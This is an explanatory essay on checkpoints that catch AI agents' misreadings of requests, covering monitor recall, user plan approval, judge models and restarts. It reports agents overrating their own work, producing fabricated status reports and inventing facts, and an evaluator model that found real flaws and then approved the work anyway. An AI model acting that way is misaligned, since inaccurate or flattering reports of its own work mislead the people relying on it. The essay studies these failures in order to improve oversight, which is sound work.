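Agents rarely notice a misreading unprompted, so developers add checkpoints, which are planned pauses where the agent, a person or another model compares the work with the request before the run continues. A checkpoint's ability to reveal a misreading depends largely on the information it uses.

| Source | What the check compares | What it can reveal | Main cost | Evidence |
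|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own restatement | Later work with the agent's plan or notes | Skipped or forgotten items, but no error in the plan itself | A little extra text | Weak results for self-checking in general |
| The original request | The work with the user's exact words | Missed or altered requirements, but not gaps in the request | Rereading, often by a second model | A trial of detection, without any repair |
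| The user | The agent's plan or work with what the user wants | Any misreading the user can recognise | The user's time and attention | Trials of answers and corrections, case reports on plan approval |
| The environment | The agent's beliefs with files, databases and tool results | Wrong facts, and wrong meanings if a document records the right one | Extra tool calls | Trials in simple games |
| An independent judge model | The run with whatever sources the judge receives | Depends on those sources | More model calls, and harm to runs that were going well | Trials with mixed results |

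### The agent's own restatement

The easiest check is to have the agent reread its plan and confirm that it is on track. Suppose the harness triggers this check at step 16 of the Q1 run. The plan is to query sales from 1 January to 31 March and then draw the charts. The agent has finished the query and is about to draw the charts, so it reports that everything is in order. The plan no longer contains the manager's term "Q1", so nothing in it prompts the agent to ask what the term meant. The context now contains another statement that the work is correct, which could make the misreading harder to fix.

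Rereading the plan can still catch other errors, such as forgetting the regional breakdown or drifting into an analysis of prices.

Agents also tend to overrate their own work. An engineer at Anthropic who built a system for long coding runs found that agents confidently praised their work even when a person would have called it mediocre. The problem was worst in design tasks, which have no objective test.

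A restatement is more useful if the user reads it. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for agents that work with people, distinguishes acknowledging a request from giving evidence of having understood it. "I'll prepare the Q1 report" only acknowledges the request, whereas "I'll cover sales from 1 January to 31 March" gives the manager an interpretation they could object to immediately. In one of the paper's examples, a travel agent explains that it would choose airports by how close they are, and the user replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100.

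### The original request, read afresh

A check can instead compare the agent's work with the user's exact words. In the Q1 run, this means comparing the manager's "Q1" with a query for January to March, and a careful reader can see that the agent had to choose a meaning. The message doesn't show whether it chose correctly, so a reader who also assumes that Q1 starts in January will approve the query. Rereading works better when the request contains what the agent missed, as with the robot that overlooked the word "mismatching".

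Zhao and colleagues measured how much giving the task's requirements to a monitor helps it, where a monitor is a separate model that watches an unfinished run. They cut 300 failed and 300 successful runs at various points to produce 2,659 partial runs. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read these without being told how the runs ended and judged whether each had already reached lock-in. The researchers gave it either the task's name alone or the name and the core requirements.

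The requirements raised the monitor's recall, the share of locked-in runs it flagged, from 18.2% to 28.8%. The gain depended on the cause of the failure.

| Cause of the decisive error | Recall with the task's name only | Recall with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Environment errors | 38% | 42% |
| Ignored requirements | 3% | 22% |
| False premises | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gaps | 12% | 30% |

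Obstacles in the environment usually show in the agent's behaviour, so the monitor could spot them without knowing much about the task, but it could hardly notice that the agent had ignored a requirement the monitor had never seen. For false premises, the category closest to misreadings, the monitor's recall doubled, but it still missed about two thirds of them. Many false premises concern the environment, and a list of requirements wouldn't reveal that an agent was working in the wrong folder.

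The monitor's alarms were usually right (82% precision) but came late. It flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero. This may be partly because Zhao and colleagues asked it whether the run had already locked in, so an earlier warning would have been technically wrong. A monitor that looked for unverified assumptions might warn sooner, but they did not test one. They also did not pass the warnings to the agents, so the study can't show how many failures the warnings would have prevented.

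### How often to check

A low recall matters less if the monitor gets several chances. Suppose it reads the run every *k* steps, and each reading has the same probability *r* of catching a misreading, independently of the others. The misreading is equally likely to start anywhere between two checks, so the next check comes *k*/2 steps later on average. Catching the misreading takes 1/*r* checks on average, which adds 1/*r* − 1 further intervals of *k* steps. The mean delay is therefore

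*k*/2 + *k*(1/*r* − 1) = *k*(1/*r* − 1/2)

A check that runs every 10 steps with a recall of 0.288 takes about 30 steps on average to catch a misreading. The median failed run in Zhao and colleagues' study lasted only 27 steps.

More frequent checks shorten the delay but raise more false alarms. Zhao and colleagues' monitor wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the early parts of successful runs. At 3% per check, the monitor would interrupt about 26% of successful runs at least once in ten checks (1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>). The next table applies the same figures to a run of 100 steps.

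| Interval between checks | Number of checks | Mean delay | Good runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 5 | 59 steps | 14% |
| 10 steps | 10 | 30 steps | 26% |
| 5 steps | 20 | 15 steps | 46% |
| 1 step | 100 | 3 steps | 95% |

These figures are illustrative, and they assume that the checks are independent, which is doubtful. At step 20, the monitor rereads everything it read at step 10, plus ten more steps consistent with the misreading. If it accepted the January dates the first time, it will probably accept them again.

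Differences in how hard misreadings are to catch have a similar effect. Suppose easy and hard misreadings are equally common, and each check has a 50% chance of catching an easy one and a 7.6% chance of catching a hard one. The average recall is still 28.8%, but the mean delay with checks every 10 steps rises from 30 steps to about 71, because the hard ones take much longer to catch. False alarms probably cluster too, in which case the monitor would interrupt fewer than 26% of good runs, but some of them repeatedly.

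Different kinds of checks aren't necessarily independent either. An agent's own tests often share its errors, and a second model that receives the same ambiguous message may well choose the same meaning. A check is most useful when it uses information the agent lacked or ignored, such as the company's calendar.

### The user

If no document records what an ambiguous request meant, only the user can say. One common check is plan approval, in which the agent describes what it intends to do and waits for permission to start. This takes the user a few minutes and happens before the agent has built anything on a misreading.

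Approval catches a misreading only if the user can compare the plan with what they want. The manager would probably approve a plan to "query Q1 sales by region", because it repeats the ambiguous term "Q1". A plan to query sales from 1 January to 31 March would reveal the mistake.

In Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026), Jochen Lillich writes that he approved a plan from his coding agent without understanding a single word of it. The agent had connected his website to the streaming service Twitch and then proposed a follow-up task to make the connection more resilient. The proposal included a "durable subscription ownership record" and "a safe cleanup tombstone". Lillich approved it because he liked resilience and trusted the model.

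The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent reviewed the result and concluded that it had too many flaws to save. Lillich then told the first agent to split the task into smaller pieces. The second attempt produced far more code than a simple website needed, with tests for every conceivable situation. By then he had lost a day. The agent had misjudged what the website needed rather than misread a request, since it had proposed the task itself. Lillich's approval could not correct that, and the smaller pieces and passing tests made the second attempt look like a success. He concluded that he needs to understand what an agent intends to do before it writes any code.

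Even a clear plan can leave out things the user has not thought about. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), some participants asked an agent to buy toothpaste and mentioned a brand only when they saw the agent choosing a different one. Watching the agent's early work can therefore catch misreadings that the user missed when approving the plan. A developer writing in *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025) reports that agents frequently jumped to the wrong conclusion when the requirements lacked detail. Someone watching at the beginning needed attention more than expertise to catch these mistakes.

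Few people will watch every run closely, though. *Plover* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its screens, discusses "intervention fatigue", the burden of supervising an agent as it works. It proposes keeping an editable plan visible so that the user can correct the part that has gone wrong without rechecking the whole task. It is still unclear how a visible plan affects users' trust and the care they take in checking.

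### When the agent should stop and ask

The laboratories' 2026 guidance for long-running agents tries to limit interruptions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests telling the model to pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide. The Q1 agent could follow this rule and never pause, because a database query is reversible and the agent believes it already knows what Q1 means. The guide's prompt against overplanning also tells the model not to re-derive facts "already established in the conversation". If the agent has written its guess into the conversation, it can mistake the guess for one of those facts.

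According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result. The guide also gives developers prompts that make the model ask fewer questions. One tells it to finish all the work it already has permission for, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result".

This would help someone in Lillich's position, because a finished page is easier to judge than a technical plan. But it also delays the user's check until the agent has done most of the work, and an answer about a missing goal seems most useful near the start. If the agent briefly stated its interpretation and kept working, the user could object early. In earlier guidance, OpenAI similarly told the model to proceed with routine decisions but flag any assumptions to the user.

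Users can also reduce the need for checks by explaining more at the start. Anthropic's guide recommends telling the model who the work is for and what it will enable. If the manager had written that the report was for a meeting about the new fiscal year, the agent would have had a clue to the right quarter. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* warns that Claude fills gaps in a vague request with assumptions from common industry practice, which may not suit the task. The agent made this kind of assumption when it took the quarter to be January to March.

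### How users repair a breakdown

How users respond when they see that something has gone wrong seems to matter. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website. The Stanford University researchers designed the questions, and Anthropic used an automated tool to classify the conversations without showing them to the researchers.

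About half of the conversations contained friction, which Shao and colleagues define as anything that slowed the user's progress. In 42% of those conversations, the friction had more than one source. Typically, the user left something out and the model then misinterpreted the request, which is close to the Q1 case.

The researchers counted friction as productive if it led to clarification, refinement or learning. The outcome varied with what the user did next.

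| User's response | Share with a productive outcome |
|---|---|
| Challenges the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asks for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrects a factual error | 76.8% |
| Asks clarifying questions or otherwise probes for a misunderstanding | 67.1% |
| Repairs the misunderstanding directly (all forms) | 61.8% |

Rewording the request without changing its substance worked less well, and 19.8% of conversations in which users did this ended unproductively. Telling the model what it got wrong seems to help more, perhaps because a reworded request can leave the same assumption in place.

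The study is observational, so it can't show that one response works better than another for the same problem. A user who can correct a factual error already knows the answer, while one who keeps rewording may not know what is wrong. A productive outcome also doesn't mean the model completed the task. The sample excludes Anthropic's agent products, such as Claude Code, where a misreading can also end up in files.

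### The environment

An agent can test many of its beliefs against the files, databases and services around it. For example, the Q1 agent could search the company's documents for "fiscal year" before writing the query. This takes a few tool calls, but the agent first has to recognise that the belief needs checking.

An agent can give a wrong answer even when the evidence against it is on the screen. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes two failed runs in which the agent's final answer contradicted something visible at that same step. In one, the page showed an explicit "pending" status. A rule to compare the answer with the page before sending it could have caught both errors. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

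Anthropic's guide for Fable 5 recommends a rule of this kind, under which the model checks each claim in a progress report against a tool result. Anthropic reports that this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its tests, but gives no figures. The rule would not expose the Q1 error, because the agent's claim that it has totalled the sales for January to March is true and a tool result supports it.

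Another approach is to have two models describe the environment independently and check their descriptions for contradictions. Many systems already divide the work between a planner, which sets the next sub-goal, and an actor, which chooses the actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, had both models fill in the same short form about what they saw, such as where an object was. A program then compared the forms. The two models contradicted each other at least once in 85% of the failed runs analysed. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles, its two forms differed at 41.6% of the handovers.

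The 85% doesn't show that the contradictions caused the failures, but a controlled test suggests that wrong beliefs about the state do harm. The researchers gave an actor a sub-goal that was impossible in its current position and varied only the extra information it received. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly handed the sub-goal back to the planner 0.4% of the time with no extra information, 94.5% of the time with the relevant facts, and 0.1% of the time with a random description in the same format.

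ConPAct, the researchers' method, pauses the run when the forms disagree and has both models discuss the disputed points. This raised success in MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world tasks, from 38.6% to 54.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner and GPT-5.6 Terra as the actor. In another comparison, supplying the true state raised the same pair's success from 47.2% to 84.1%, but few real tasks come with a perfect record of the environment.

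ConPAct needs no outside source, which makes it widely usable but limits what it can find. If its two models contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree on a mistake. In the Q1 run, the planner would give the actor a sub-goal with January dates, and the actor would have no reason to dispute it. Separating the two roles is therefore more likely to catch a misread fact than a misread request.

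### An independent judge

A judge model can compare the run with the request, the environment or both, and it doesn't have to defend earlier decisions. Anthropic's guide recommends that Fable 5 check its work at regular intervals on long runs using subagents, separate copies that start with a fresh context and compare the work with the specification. Anthropic says these tend to do better than self-critique. They can still miss a misreading if the specification they receive contains it.

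Wang, Wen and colleagues considered which controls might have caught the errors in their 95 failed runs. For each run, Claude listed every control that could have detected the error and reached the part of the system it affected, then chose the most direct one.

| Control | Share of runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 74% | 11 |
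| A task contract, fixed before work starts | 67% | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Rules for ending stalled runs | 40% | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Review by a person | 33% | 0 |

A task contract states the goal, the limits and what counts as finished. In the Q1 case, it might include the exact dates of the quarter, so the manager could correct them before the work began.

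Wang, Wen and colleagues based these percentages on reading the logs and did not rerun any agent with a control in place. The 74% holds only if the judge reads the right evidence and understands it, and real judges often don't. The six judges that Rahman and colleagues tested usually missed the first mistake in software and command-line runs, even when they could read the whole run. The Villanova sample contains no successful runs, so it can't show how many of those each control would have disrupted.

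Claude labeled 44 of the 95 runs as having a verifier that approved a wrong result, but the underlying errors varied. In 16 of those runs an agent had made a wrong decision, and in another 16 it had invented something. In six, an agent had passed on a garbled task, so the verifier could approve a correct answer to the wrong question. To catch these errors, a judge would have to examine the agent's reasoning in the first group, the source of the claim in the second, and the user's original message in the third.

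The Anthropic engineer's coding system combines a judge with a task contract. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. A generator then builds the application in stages, and an evaluator tests each stage by clicking through the running program. Before each stage, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, then negotiates with the evaluator until they agree. One stage had 27 test criteria.

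The engineer asked the system and a single agent to each build a program for making simple video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters did not respond to the controls. The system's version was playable, though it cost over 20 times as much. This is only one comparison, and it doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the planner had also made the specification far more ambitious.

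The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning. In early runs it found real problems, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. The engineer also kept the planner's specification general, because a wrong detail there would have spread to everything built later. The evaluator would have had trouble catching that kind of error, since it judged the work against contracts derived from the specification.

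Newer models may need less checking of some kinds. With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the run, because the model could reliably do more of the work on its own. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report, relays Anthropic's advice to remove older verification instructions for Claude Opus 5 because they make the model check too much. These changes suit models that make fewer slips, but if a misreading remains, a single evaluation at the end will find it when there is the most work to redo.

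### Interrupting a run can make it worse

A check also has to improve the run after it raises an alarm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this with a small critic model that predicted whether an agent would fail. The critic rated a failing case as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time.

When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and warned the agent that it was likely to fail. The researchers tried each method with two settings of the critic. The table gives the success rate without the critic and with the best of the four versions.

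| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA (research and tool use) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Intervening helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway. Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple balance. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent would fail without help, *q* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it ruins. Then

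change in success rate = *p* × *q* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

In a pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of tasks. The intervention rescued about 12% of these failures and ruined about 56% of the successes, raising the overall success rate by between four and five percentage points. If both rates stayed the same, the success rate of an agent that failed only half of its tasks would fall by 22 points.

Interrupting good runs is a problem for checks aimed at misreadings, because most runs may not contain a misreading. Suppose 10% of runs would fail because of a misreading, and a monitor rescues 30% of those, raising the success rate by three percentage points. If the monitor also interrupts 26% of the runs that would have succeeded, and one in eight of the interrupted runs then fails, almost all of that gain is lost.

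The interventions in this trial were crude, since neither told the agent what was wrong. A specific message, such as "check which months the company counts as Q1", should do less damage than a general warning and be easier to act on. The agents were also either small or now outdated. Still, Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor of failure would have raised success by only four to eight points, because the agents handled mid-run corrections badly.

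A more specific kind of intervention did better in a trial on software repair. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* describes LivePlan, which uses fixed rules to detect trouble, such as an agent repeating an action or submitting a repair without testing it. LivePlan can ask a stronger model to suggest the next step, but only when a rule applies. The trial compared this with asking the stronger model for advice every five steps. The table shows the share of issues solved, with the average cost per issue in brackets.

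| Agent's model | No advice | Advice every five steps | Advice when a rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 21.8% ($0.05) | 28.8% ($0.12) | 34.1% ($0.15) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% ($0.78) | 26.1% ($0.84) | 28.4% ($1.04) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.5% ($0.24) | 54.5% ($0.32) | 58.0% ($0.24) |

One run shows how advice on a fixed schedule can go wrong. At step 10, the agent opened the exact location of the bug in the code, but the adviser wrongly concluded that the agent had not found it and recommended more searching. The adviser did not suggest a repair until step 15, after the agent had already decided to stop.

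LivePlan's rules detect unproductive behaviour, but a misreading may not cause any. The Q1 agent finds its data, builds a table, tests it and writes the report without repeating itself, so none of the rules would apply. The gains therefore show that well-timed advice can help a struggling agent, but they are little evidence that it would help one working smoothly on the wrong task.

*AgentTether* (2026) compares the run with the goal more directly. It supervises a second attempt at a failed task, using the original goal and advice drawn from the first attempt. It checks the run when a tool returns a result and averages recent scores so that one exploratory step doesn't trigger an intervention. When it intervenes, it chooses the least disruptive response.

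### Restarts and saved states

When a check finds a misreading, the agent can continue from where it is, return to a saved state or start again. A saved state is a stored copy of the files and context, so returning to one removes everything the agent built after that point, but not whatever led to the misreading.

In the Q1 example, the harness could restore the run to the end of step 1. The agent would see the same message about "Q1" and the same list of tables, and would again think "Q1" more likely meant January to March. It might choose the fiscal quarter this time, but that would be unlikely without new information, such as the dates or the calendar.

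Wang, Wen and colleagues judged from the logs that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, they thought the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored run would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had reached shared information outside the agent's own state. A saved state also can't detect an error, which is probably why Claude listed saved states as a control that would have caught the error in only one run.

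Starting a new session with a complete restatement of the task removes the faulty context and supplies the missing information. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* recommends revising the prompt and opening a new session when a run gets out of control. Laban and Hayashi's experiments support this indirectly, since models did much better with a complete request in one message than with the same details restated at the end of a long conversation. Those conversations didn't involve files, however. If the Q1 agent's table is still on the disk as "q1_revenue", a new agent with the right dates in its instructions might find the table and reuse it.

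In the Stanford data, users restarted in just 0.8% of the conversations with friction. Shao and colleagues could count only restarts within the same chat, so a user who opened a new chat would have looked like someone who had given up.

Whether a restart helps also depends on who writes the new instructions. The LivePlan researchers tested SAGE, a method in which a stronger model reads a finished run and writes a new plan for another attempt. The share of issues solved rose from 13.2% to 18.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 21.8% to 18.8% with DeepSeek V3 and from 52.5% to 50.4% with MiniMax M2.5. In one case, the new plan introduced a false premise by sending the agent to a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first 10 steps looking for the file and stopped without fixing the issue, although it had solved the same issue on its first attempt.

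Automatic resets carry a similar risk. The Anthropic engineer used them with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up early as its context filled. The harness cleared the context and started a new agent with a file describing the current state and the next steps. This removes the old agent's reasoning, but if the file lists "Q1 revenue, January to March" as finished, the new agent inherits the misreading as settled.

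A user can also correct the agent without stopping it. OpenAI's guide describes a feature that lets a user send GPT-6 new instructions while it works, without losing the work it has already done. This saves effort when most of the work is sound. After a misreading, though, someone still has to decide which parts of the work to discard, and the agent may keep too much.

Restarting the agent or restoring a saved state doesn't undo actions outside the agent's own files. If the Q1 agent has already emailed its report to the board, restoring the folder won't recall the email. A restored agent can also repeat an action because its context no longer shows that it took that action. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that some current systems can make the same payment twice this way.
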